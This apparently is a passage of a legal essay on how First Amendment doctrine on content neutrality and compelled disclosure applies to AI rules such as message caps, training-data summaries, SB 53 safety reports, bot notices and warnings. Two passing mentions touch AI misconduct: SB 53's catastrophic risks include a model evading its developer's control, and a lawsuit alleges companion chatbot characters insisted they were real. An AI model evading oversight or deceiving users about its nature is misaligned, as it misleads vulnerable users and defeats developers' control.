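Two radio stations that use the same frequency in the same area make each other unintelligible. Congress responded by creating a licensing system in the Radio Act of 1927. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court used the scarcity of frequencies to justify rules about what licensed stations had to air. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the case began when the Rev. Billy James Hargis made allegations on a Pennsylvania station about a journalist, who demanded free airtime to respond. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, sided with the journalist. Its fairness doctrine required stations to discuss public issues and give each side fair coverage.

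The Court reasoned that if 100 people want licenses and only ten frequencies exist, the government has to turn most of them away. Nobody can therefore have a right to broadcast like the right to speak or publish, and a licensee has no better constitutional claim to the frequency than the people who were turned away. The government could have divided each frequency among several users by the day or week, which would have been more drastic than making one licensee give some time to other people. The Court called the right of viewers and listeners, not that of broadcasters, "paramount."

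Dividing a frequency by the hour would have been content-neutral, but the duty to offer a reply depended on what a station had said. A personal attack or a political endorsement triggered it, so an official had to judge whether the station had broadcast one. The Court upheld the rules because it gave broadcasters weaker protection than other speakers. The broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversial subjects to escape the duty. The Court called this speculative but said it could reconsider if experience proved them right. In 1987 the FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine after concluding that it did discourage stations from covering controversial issues.

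The rules on broadcast indecency are content-based, although their set hours make them look more like time, place and manner rules. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), a New York radio station had played, at about two in the afternoon, George Carlin's monologue about words one can't say on the air. A man who heard it with his young son complained. The Supreme Court allowed the FCC to treat the broadcast as indecent, reasoning that radio intrudes into the home and that even small children can hear it. FCC rules now forbid indecent broadcasts between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. These rules are content-based because the FCC has to decide whether a program depicts or describes sexual or excretory matters in a patently offensive way. A state rule forbidding chatbots to discuss dieting before 10 p.m. would be content-based for the same reason.

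Federal limits on children's television advertising are closer to neutral but still depend on content. The Children's Television Act of 1990 limits advertising to 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. These caps apply only to commercial matter in programs made for children aged twelve and under, so someone has to classify both the program and the message. The caps don't favor one advertiser's message over another's, and courts generally give advertising less protection than other speech. A legislature could probably defend a cap on sponsored messages in a chatbot's replies on those grounds, but not a cap on replies about politics.

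Congress tried to apply the reasoning of the broadcasting cases to the internet in the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Act made it a crime to knowingly send indecent messages to minors, or to display patently offensive material online where minors could see it. The government cited *Pacifica* and described the law as a kind of zoning. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck these provisions down. It found that the internet, unlike broadcasting, had no long history of government regulation, no shortage of frequencies and no comparable ability to intrude on people who had not gone looking for the material. The internet offered almost unlimited room at low cost, and users rarely came across sexual material by accident. *Pacifica* had also concerned when a station could air a monologue, whereas the Act applied at all hours. The Court refused to treat the Act as a time, place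 and manner rule because its purpose was to protect children from the effects of the speech's content.

After *Reno*, courts are unlikely to accept a scarcity argument for AI rules. Computing power is expensive and often in short supply, but one company's chatbot does not interfere with another's. A legislature that wants lenient review will have to write a content-neutral rule.

### Cable television and the need for evidence

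In 1992 Congress required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations, and systems with more than twelve channels had to set aside as much as a third of their capacity for them. About 40 percent of households had no cable and depended on free broadcasts. Cable companies competed with broadcasters for viewers and advertisers, and Congress feared they would drop local stations, which would then lose revenue and decline or close.

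In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend *Red Lion* to cable, where signals do not interfere with one another. But it held that the "must-carry" rules were content-neutral because they distinguished programmers by how they transmitted their programs, not by what the programs said. A station qualified by broadcasting over the air, whether it showed news or cartoons. Justice O'Connor, joined by three colleagues, disagreed, citing passages in the Act that praised local news and educational programs as evidence that Congress had preferred broadcasters partly for their content. The majority replied that Congress could consider broadcasting worth preserving without considering its programs better than cable's.

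The government still did not win in 1994. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, said the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rules would actually reduce them. The record did not show that local stations were in serious danger, or how much cable programming the rules would displace. The Court sent the case back to the trial court, where the record grew to tens of thousands of pages over another 18 months of fact-finding.

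When the case returned, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997). The Court began with evidence that cable companies had the power to harm broadcasters. Cable served at least 60 percent of households in 1992, and only 1 percent of communities had more than one cable system. The ten largest operators had increased their share of subscribers from just under 42 percent in 1985 to nearly 54 percent in 1989. Evidence also showed that many operators had a financial interest in the channels that competed with local stations for space. In one memo, a company ordered every system to carry an affiliated movie channel and told any system without a free channel to "make one free." Cable companies had already dropped significant numbers of local stations.

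The Court had even more specific evidence about the burden on cable operators, who had met their obligations 87 percent of the time by using empty channels. 94.5 percent of cable systems had not dropped any programming, and the rest had dropped an average of 1.22 services each. Nationwide, the rules had put broadcast stations on 5,880 cable channels, and the cable companies conceded that they would drop most of those stations if the rules disappeared. Those 5,880 channels were therefore both the burden on cable companies and the benefit to broadcasters, and the Court concluded that the two matched.

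In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, the U.S. Supreme Court asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, not whether that conclusion was right. The number of broadcast stations and their advertising revenue had kept growing without must-carry, though more slowly, and the Court admitted that this could support the opposite conclusion. It also declined to search for the least intrusive alternative, such as subsidies for weak stations or a switch that let viewers change between cable and an antenna. O'Connor, dissenting again, argued that the Court's earlier opinion had rested on a far more serious threat than the loss of "a few" stations.

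Someone drafting an AI law can learn from the kind of evidence that Congress and the government assembled in *Turner*. A legislature considering an hourly message cap should find out how many users exceed sixty messages, what they use the system for, and whether the harm is concentrated among them. If nearly everyone who reaches the cap is a programmer or a novelist, the cap burdens people who get little benefit from it. Most state legislatures will struggle to build a record like the one in *Turner*, which included three years of congressional hearings.

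### Robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calling a mobile phone with an automatic dialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented or the call is for an emergency. Apart from the emergency exception, the ban depends on the technology used and whether the person consented, so a charity, a political campaign and a company selling car warranties all need the same permission.

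In 2015 Congress exempted calls made solely to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government from its restrictions on automated calls. A caller could then use a recording to ask someone to repay a government-backed student loan, but not to ask the same person to vote. Political consultants who wanted to send automated messages to voters sued, and in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption violated the First Amendment. Five justices considered it a content distinction that failed strict scrutiny, a standard the government conceded it could not meet. Justice Sotomayor thought it failed even intermediate scrutiny.

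Seven justices agreed to remove the exemption and leave the rest of the ban in force, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls. The justices relied on a clause that preserves the remaining provisions when a court invalidates one of them. Justice Gorsuch objected that this gave the challengers no relief and merely silenced the debt collectors as well. For a legislature, though, the outcome was fairly good. The Court could remove the exemption cleanly because Congress had written a neutral rule first and added the exemption separately 24 years later.

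South Carolina banned unsolicited recorded calls if they were commercial or political, and police arrested Robert Cahaly, a political consultant, over recorded calls he had made in 2010. In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the ban was content-based because it singled out calls on those subjects. It failed strict scrutiny because the state could have protected people's peace at home by limiting the hours of calls, requiring callers to identify themselves or keeping a do-not-call list. The ban also left other recorded calls unrestricted, however many people received. The court could not save the ban by deleting the content-based words, because they defined which calls were banned and no neutral rule would have remained.

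Exemptions can be written without referring to subjects. Indiana's robocall law exempted schools calling parents, employers calling workers about schedules, and businesses calling existing customers. In *Patriotic Veterans v. Indiana* (2017), another federal appeals court upheld the law because these exemptions depended on the relationship between caller and recipient, not on what the caller said. An AI rule is safest with no exemptions, but where one is necessary, a relationship, a technical feature or a person's consent is a better basis than a topic. For example, an hourly message cap could exempt a hospital's own patients, but an exemption for conversations about health would put the whole cap at risk of being struck down.

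The 1991 wording turned out to cover a technology Congress had not foreseen. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. In February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Act, and it refused to make an exception for software that behaves like a live agent. Callers who use such a voice therefore need consent even if the message is true, so no one has to decide whether it is deceptive. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent and at the start of each call.

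The neutral rule does not stop a caller from lying in their own voice, or from using an artificial voice to lie to someone who has agreed to receive the calls. The FCC fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million for falsifying the number that appeared on voters' phones. The FCC's rules for home landlines also allow callers to leave up to three recorded non-commercial messages in thirty days without consent, so a campaign can send an AI-voiced message to a landline that it could not send to a mobile phone. Because this exemption favors non-commercial calls, it is open to the same kind of challenge as the one for debt collectors.

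The FCC's ruling also carries less weight than it did in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits under the Act may interpret it for themselves instead of following the FCC. Judges will probably still agree that a synthetic voice is artificial, since that is what the word ordinarily means. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Court limited the Act's provision on automatic dialers to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, which excludes many modern systems that dial from a stored list. Congress had defined the dialer by how it worked inside, so the definition missed many later designs, but its description of the voice still applies because it depends on what the recipient hears.

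### Delays and prompts online

Loudspeakers, cable channels and telephone lines are all physical means of delivery. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that government can treat the design of websites and apps similarly. They use "friction" for features that slow people down or make them do a little work, such as a delay before a post appears, a prompt to read an article before sharing it, or a test that separates people from bots. Companies already use friction, sometimes against their customers. Frischmann and Benesch describe an iPhone setting that let users switch on location tracking with one tap but showed a warning and asked for confirmation when they tried to switch it off. They want the state to require some kinds of friction and perhaps limit others.

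Frischmann and Benesch mainly argue that disputes about delivery usually concern a speaker's reach, meaning the attempt to get other people's attention. The neighbors in the Central Park case objected to the volume, regardless of what music was played. Frischmann and Benesch trace the government's power over such conflicts to *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), in which the Supreme Court upheld a license requirement for parades and reasoned that civil liberties depend on public order. They argue that people online share limited time and limited opportunities to be seen. This scarcity of audience attention differs from the scarcity that the Court rejected in *Reno*, which concerned network capacity.

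Frischmann and Benesch compare online spaces to a shared pasture, where too many sheep may exhaust the grass, and sheep and donkeys may fight. Rules about time, place and manner can deal with crowding and with conflicts between users, but they are poorly suited to harms from what users produce, because rules about those harms will almost always depend on content. They also argue that friction easily leaves open other ways to communicate, since it makes communication slower or less convenient but not impossible.

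One of their deliberately extreme examples, a five-second delay on all international internet traffic, would be content-neutral, but they expect it to struggle under intermediate scrutiny because it would be hard to justify five seconds instead of two. A more plausible rule would let close contacts exchange messages instantly, but delay messages between acquaintances by some seconds and those between strangers by minutes. Like Indiana's robocall exceptions, this rule depends on the relationship between sender and recipient. Platforms could also show prompts before every post, or at random if people began to ignore constant prompts, but a warning shown only on sensitive videos would not be content-neutral.

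Frischmann and Benesch's argument is weakest on the purpose of these rules. They repeatedly present friction as a way to reduce misinformation, and they count reducing the spread of false information among the interests that would justify a limit on forwarding messages. But whether information is false depends on what it says. They acknowledge that since *Reed*, neutral wording doesn't make a rule content-neutral if its justification refers to content, but they don't explain how their justification avoids this problem. A state would do better to defend a delay as a way to prevent crowding or give people time to think.

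It would then need evidence that the delay works. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge that researchers have rarely studied digital friction rigorously outside privacy and security, and that companies usually keep their results private. They cite research in which warnings that interrupted users changed behavior more than warnings that didn't, but this offers little guidance on how long a delay should last. They also quote the law professor Leslie Kendrick as saying that almost all laws pass intermediate scrutiny, but the abortion-clinic buffer zone in *McCullen* did not, and must-carry survived only after the government had filled the gaps in its record. In 2022, Ellen Goodman thought that the neutral measures proposed in a Senate bill, such as screen-time alerts, would probably not survive a First Amendment challenge.

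The comparison with noise also fits some uses of AI better than others. Trenton could protect people on the street because they had not chosen to hear the sound truck. People who receive automated calls or find a discussion forum full of machine-written posts are in a similar position. But someone talking to a chatbot has asked for the next message, so a state that wants to delay or limit it has to justify the rule by harm to that person, such as lost sleep. The loudspeaker cases offer little support for that justification.

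## Can the law require disclosure without dictating a message?

A state could regulate chatbots by requiring disclosures instead of restricting conversations. It could require developers to publish summaries of their training data, chatbots to tell users that they are machines, or apps to display a mental health warning. Although these laws stop nobody from saying anything, courts often review them more strictly than an hourly message cap, because a cap applies whatever the chatbot says, while a disclosure law tells someone what to say.

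In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their recent collections had gone to charity. The figure was true, and many donors would have wanted to know it. The Court still treated the law as content-based, because forcing people to say something they would have left out changes the content of their speech. It pointed out that North Carolina could publish the figures itself.

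By this reasoning, a disclosure law is almost never content-neutral. It can have a neutral trigger, such as the amount of computing power a developer used, but the state can't explain why it wants the disclosure without referring to the information in it. When courts uphold disclosure laws, it is usually because the laws compel commercial speech, which courts protect less than other speech.

### The lighter tests for commercial speech

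The usual test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertising that promoted the use of electricity. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) summarizes the test as requiring the government to show that it has a substantial interest and that the regulation directly advances that interest and goes no further than the interest requires. This is a form of intermediate scrutiny, so a law requiring disclosures that count as commercial speech faces roughly the same test as a message cap.

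*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an easier test for compelled disclosure. An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact about his own service. Under *Zauderer*, the government may compel a disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that *Zauderer* applies.

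Since 2018, courts have been less willing to apply *Zauderer*. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law requiring licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The law also required unlicensed centers to disclose the plain fact that they were unlicensed. The Court held that this requirement would fail even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice, in as many as thirteen languages, could drown out a short advertisement. The Court added that it was not questioning long-established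 health and safety warnings.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories that the state chose, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. The trial court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges suggested a state could still make companies disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California's mistake was to make companies describe their policies in the state's politically loaded categories.

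In another case that year, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children. The reports were about a company's own product, but the court applied strict scrutiny because the requirement made companies "opine on" whether children might encounter harmful content. This is a more worrying precedent for AI safety reports than *X Corp.*, since a report on whether a model is dangerous also requires an opinion.

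Judges also disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends beyond misleading advertising. Some apply it to any factual disclosure about a product, while a minority would confine it to correcting deception. The Ninth Circuit left the question open in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), when it upheld an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report information about their prices. The court held that the reports were commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular drugs on the market, but it did not decide which of the lighter tests applied.

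### Training data and *xAI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013 is the first major test of these rules for AI. Since January 1, 2026, developers that offer a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes extracts from the law that list twelve topics, among them the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it includes personal information or material protected by copyright. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, whether they used synthetic data, and how the datasets further the system's purpose.

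The law has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, as well as military systems available only to a federal entity. These exemptions depend on what a system is for and who can use it, so they don't favor any topic. The law sets no penalty of its own, but the state can probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

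Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and was since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that AB 2013 compelled its speech, was too vague, and destroyed the value of its trade secrets without compensation. It also argued that California was trying to influence the viewpoints xAI's models express, by exposing their training data to criticism as biased.

Judge Jesus Bernal of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they helped people decide which AI model to use. The language about biased data that xAI cited came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and it did not appear in the statute or in any legislator's statements. A person might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data, for instance, simply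 to judge whether it would answer medical questions reliably.

Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries, but thought evidence might later show that they had little value or required more than consumers needed. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to. The vagueness claim also failed at this stage, partly because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and could not rely on ambiguities that might affect other developers.

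On the trade secrets claim, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any secret precisely enough. A summary detailed enough to inform consumers also tells competitors more, while a vague one protects the company but does less to advance the state's interest. Popular AI describes OpenAI's summary as grouping the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An illustrator who reads such a summary may learn where and when a company collected its images, but not whether it used a particular drawing. If most summaries are like this, xAI will have better evidence that they don't help consumers much.

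The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked for strict scrutiny. California replied in its brief that information to help people choose among models is "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). In a supporting brief, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared the summary to an ingredient label and urged the court to apply *Zauderer*. It argued that a test designed for voluntary advertising fits compelled reports badly. Companies write such reports because the law requires them, so a court that asked whether each report proposed a sale would find almost none of them commercial.

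Three judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, since the statute's twelve topics are only a minimum. One possible answer is that the state may demand only information that helps people evaluate a product they might use, and that a court can strike out other demands. The court had not ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remained in effect. The decision will concern only the preliminary injunction, but the court's choice of test would influence later disputes over AI disclosure in the nine states it covers.

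### What the climate cases add

Nine days before the argument, another Ninth Circuit panel decided a closely related question in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026), a case about two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Business groups had asked for a preliminary injunction against both laws.

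The court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated the reports as commercial speech because they give investors facts about a company's operations that bear on its value. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets." Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and again avoided deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. California had evidence that the reports worked, including studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting.

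The court blocked a further requirement to report emissions by suppliers, customers and others that a company does not control. It held that these reports were too loosely connected to the company's own business to be commercial speech, and that the requirement failed strict scrutiny. A company would have to gather the figures from other firms or rely on industry averages. The court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

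The financial-risk law, which the Ninth Circuit had already suspended in November 2025, also failed strict scrutiny. It required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court considered these "subjective ideological assessments" on a contested political subject. It thought California could encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly instead.

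The decision was divided and concerns only the preliminary injunction. The trial court must still decide whether the emissions law can stand without the part about other firms' emissions. If it can't, the requirement that survived will be struck down too.

AB 2013 seems closer to the emissions reports that survived. It requires a developer to describe its own product and steps it has already taken. xAI could point out that much of its data came from other people, just as supplier emissions come from other companies. But stating that a dataset contains copyrighted material is much easier than measuring another company's pollution. Explaining how the data furthers the system's purpose, which the law also requires, involves more interpretation, but the subject isn't politically sensitive.

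### Safety frameworks and risk reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety reports, which are harder to classify. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law's coverage depends on what a model outputs, but a court will also look at what the developers have to write.

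Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish basic facts, such as the model's supported languages and intended uses, and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York.

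The basic facts resemble a company's own emissions figures and should be easy to defend. The incident reports also mostly describe past events, and developers send them to officials, not the public. The frameworks may be harder to defend. *X Corp.* suggests that a state can make a company publish its existing policies, but SB 53 also makes a large developer write a policy if it has none, and specifies the subjects it must cover. A developer that had never decided when a model becomes too dangerous to release would have to form a view and publish it.

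The risk summaries are the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model helping to make biological weapons or evading its developer's control. An assessment of such a risk is a prediction organized around the state's own definition, and experts disagree sharply about how likely these events are. A challenger would cite the Ninth Circuit's reasons for blocking the climate-risk reports and the reports on harm to children.

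California could reasonably reply that SB 261 required companies to disclose how laws, lawsuits and public opinion might affect their businesses, whereas SB 53 requires disclosure of what a company's own product can do. A car manufacturer's assessment of whether its brakes might fail is also a prediction, but few people would call it ideological. SB 53 also leaves the developer free to conclude that its model poses little risk and to explain why. But this reply would not satisfy a judge who considers the idea of an AI catastrophe politically contested.

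A legislature could reduce this risk by asking developers for test results instead of opinions. A law could require a developer to publish which dangerous capabilities it tested for, who ran the tests and how the model scored, without requiring it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly recommend that legislators seek facts connected to a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of contested issues. However, most readers can't tell what a score means without the developer's interpretation. A developer that ran no tests would also have nothing to publish, so the state would need a separate rule requiring tests.

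The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *xAI v. Bonta* could matter more for these laws than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, one of the lawyers behind the brief comparing AB 2013 to an ingredient label, expects the judges to favor California. He also worries about a narrower outcome, because even intermediate scrutiny gives companies a better chance of suspending a law while they sue. A year's delay matters because a new model may appear every few months.

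### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

A notice that a user is dealing with a machine is much shorter than a safety report and involves almost no judgment. Even so, whether California's bot law applies depends partly on what the bot says. The law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability.

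An official applying this law has to examine what the bot says and why. The law may cover a bot that lies about a candidate, but it doesn't cover one that tells the same kind of lie about a vaccine unless that bot is also being used to sell something or affect an election. South Carolina's robocall ban failed in *Cahaly v. LaRosa* because of a similar distinction.

California has a better defense than South Carolina had, because its law requires an intent to deceive and lets operators keep speaking once they disclose. The provision on purchases also resembles ordinary consumer protection law. The provision on elections is more vulnerable to challenge, since political speech gets the strongest protection and even false political statements are often protected.

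A neutral version could read: "Anyone who uses an automated account to exchange messages with people must disclose, at the start of the exchange and whenever someone asks, that the account is automated." This rule applies based on automation and the exchange of messages, so an official would not need to know whether the messages were about a candidate, a vaccine or a product. The legislature should justify the rule by people's interest in knowing whether they are dealing with a human, which affects how much time and trust they want to give, and not by a wish to reduce political misinformation.

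A notice that a speaker is a machine would still be compelled speech, but *Riley* offers some support for requiring one. In a footnote, the Supreme Court said that North Carolina could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, even though it could not make them state what share of donations they had turned over to charity. A machine notice similarly identifies the speaker without commenting on the message.

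A neutral trigger makes the rule less well tailored, however. It would cover a hobbyist's poetry bot and an automated account that posts political satire, neither of which is selling anything, so the state could not rely on the lighter tests for commercial speech. One solution is to place the duty on companies that offer chatbots to the public. The notice would then state a fact about a product, which is the kind of disclosure *Zauderer* fits best. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots uses another limit that doesn't depend on topic. It requires a notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human.

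The wording and size of the notice also matter. After *NIFLA*, a state should not make a company repeat a long statement in many languages or give it more space than the message it accompanies. A short notice at the start of a chat is easier to defend. Labels inside images, audio and video raise additional technical problems. Requiring periodic reminders to take a break regulates how people use a system as well as what they know about it.

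### Warnings about mental health

Warnings are the hardest disclosures to defend because they usually require a company to tell customers that its product is harmful. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit has treated them. In 2019 it upheld a local requirement that shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The phone notice could refer to an existing federal guideline, while the cancer warnings implied that the disputed risk was real.

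Several states have required warnings on social media, and NetChoice, the trade association behind the Virginia case, has sued over them. Colorado's law would have required platforms to notify users under eighteen when they had spent an hour on the service in a day or were using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Platforms could write their own notices, but the notices had to help young people understand how social media affects the developing brain and their health. In November 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, finding that NetChoice was likely to win its compelled-speech claim.

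Minnesota requires a mental health warning when people log in to social media. According to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*, NetChoice argues that the law turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state. The state was defending the law in federal court in July 2026. On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York, whose warning law applies to platforms with features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. NetChoice's announcement of the suit, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), objects that the state would write the warnings itself.

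None of the three triggers depends on what users read or post. Colorado chose time of use, Minnesota chose logging in, and New York chose the platform's design. If these states had required platforms to pause their feeds at those moments, they would have had a good argument that the rule was neutral. They required a message instead, so the neutral trigger does not settle the case. The states can point to the long history of health warnings, which the Supreme Court said in *NIFLA* it was not disturbing. But they will have to show that social media's harm to mental health is as well established as the dangers of tobacco, and the research on it is much more disputed.

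A warning on a chatbot would face the same problem. "Long conversations with this product may harm your mental health" is a contestable medical claim, and the evidence about chatbots is newer than the evidence about social media. "This product is an AI system and is not a licensed therapist" states a fact about the product and would be much safer legally. A state that wants to make the broader claim can do so itself, through schools, doctors or advertisements, because the First Amendment doesn't prevent a government from expressing its own views. These channels reach fewer users at the moment they open the app.

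### How people respond to disclosure

Even a disclosure requirement that survives in court may not change what people do. The evidence on notices that tell people they are dealing with a machine is mixed. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. An undisclosed chatbot sold as effectively as skilled employees and about four times as effectively as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call reduced purchases by nearly 80 percent, and customers regarded the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The notice affected customers' decisions, but it may have led some to reject a useful offer.

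*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019) reports a similar effect in a game where two players do best over time by cooperating but can each gain in the short run by betraying the other. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate when people believed the bots were human, but they lost this advantage when people were told the truth. A notice can therefore reduce cooperation even when the machine is behaving well.

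Labels on political messages have had much less effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed more than 1,500 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Most participants believed the label they saw, but it did not significantly change how much the argument shifted their opinions. Disclosure may have mattered more in the sales calls because a customer deciding whether to accept a loan over the phone also has to decide whether to trust the caller, whereas a reader can judge a written argument on its merits. If so, a notice that a machine is involved would do more against impersonation than against persuasion.

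Emotional attachment may be even harder to prevent with a notice. The app that Sewell Setzer used displayed a reminder above its chats that everything the characters said was made up, which would have satisfied a rule that required only that reminder. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in 2024 that Setzer knew he was not talking to a real person but became deeply attached to the character. One case can't establish how most users respond, and Setzer's mother alleges that characters on the app contradicted the reminder by insisting that they were real.

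Public reports work differently because they can be effective even if few users read them. Journalists, investors and researchers can read them and put pressure on the company, which may be why emissions fell after emissions reporting became mandatory. Researchers who supported California in the xAI case argued that keeping training data secret can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that inflate a model's scores (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). A broad public summary may not expose all of this, but it gives outsiders somewhere to start.

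Disclosure requirements still don't prohibit harmful acts. A developer can comply with AB 2013 by reporting that its data includes personal information, then keep using that data unless another law prevents it. SB 53 goes slightly further by penalizing a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, but the developer chooses how cautious the framework is. A chatbot can disclose that it is a machine and then encourage a teenager to fast. A notice to the user also doesn't protect anyone outside the conversation, such as people the user intends to defraud or poison with the chatbot's help.

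## Can AI-made media be marked without judging what it shows?

A notice inside a chat reaches only the person chatting, but a provenance mark can travel with a picture or recording to people who never used the system that made it. The mark can be a visible label, a watermark or signed metadata that records how the media was made. A law can require the same mark on every image an AI system generates, whether it shows a politician or a landscape. What triggers the requirement is then content-neutral, although the mark itself is still compelled speech.

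### How the marks work

The simplest mark is a label that people can see or hear without special software. The generator can print "AI-generated" in a corner of a picture or add a spoken announcement to a recording, or a platform can display the words beside a post. But people can crop the corner, cut the announcement, or repost the picture somewhere that doesn't show the label.

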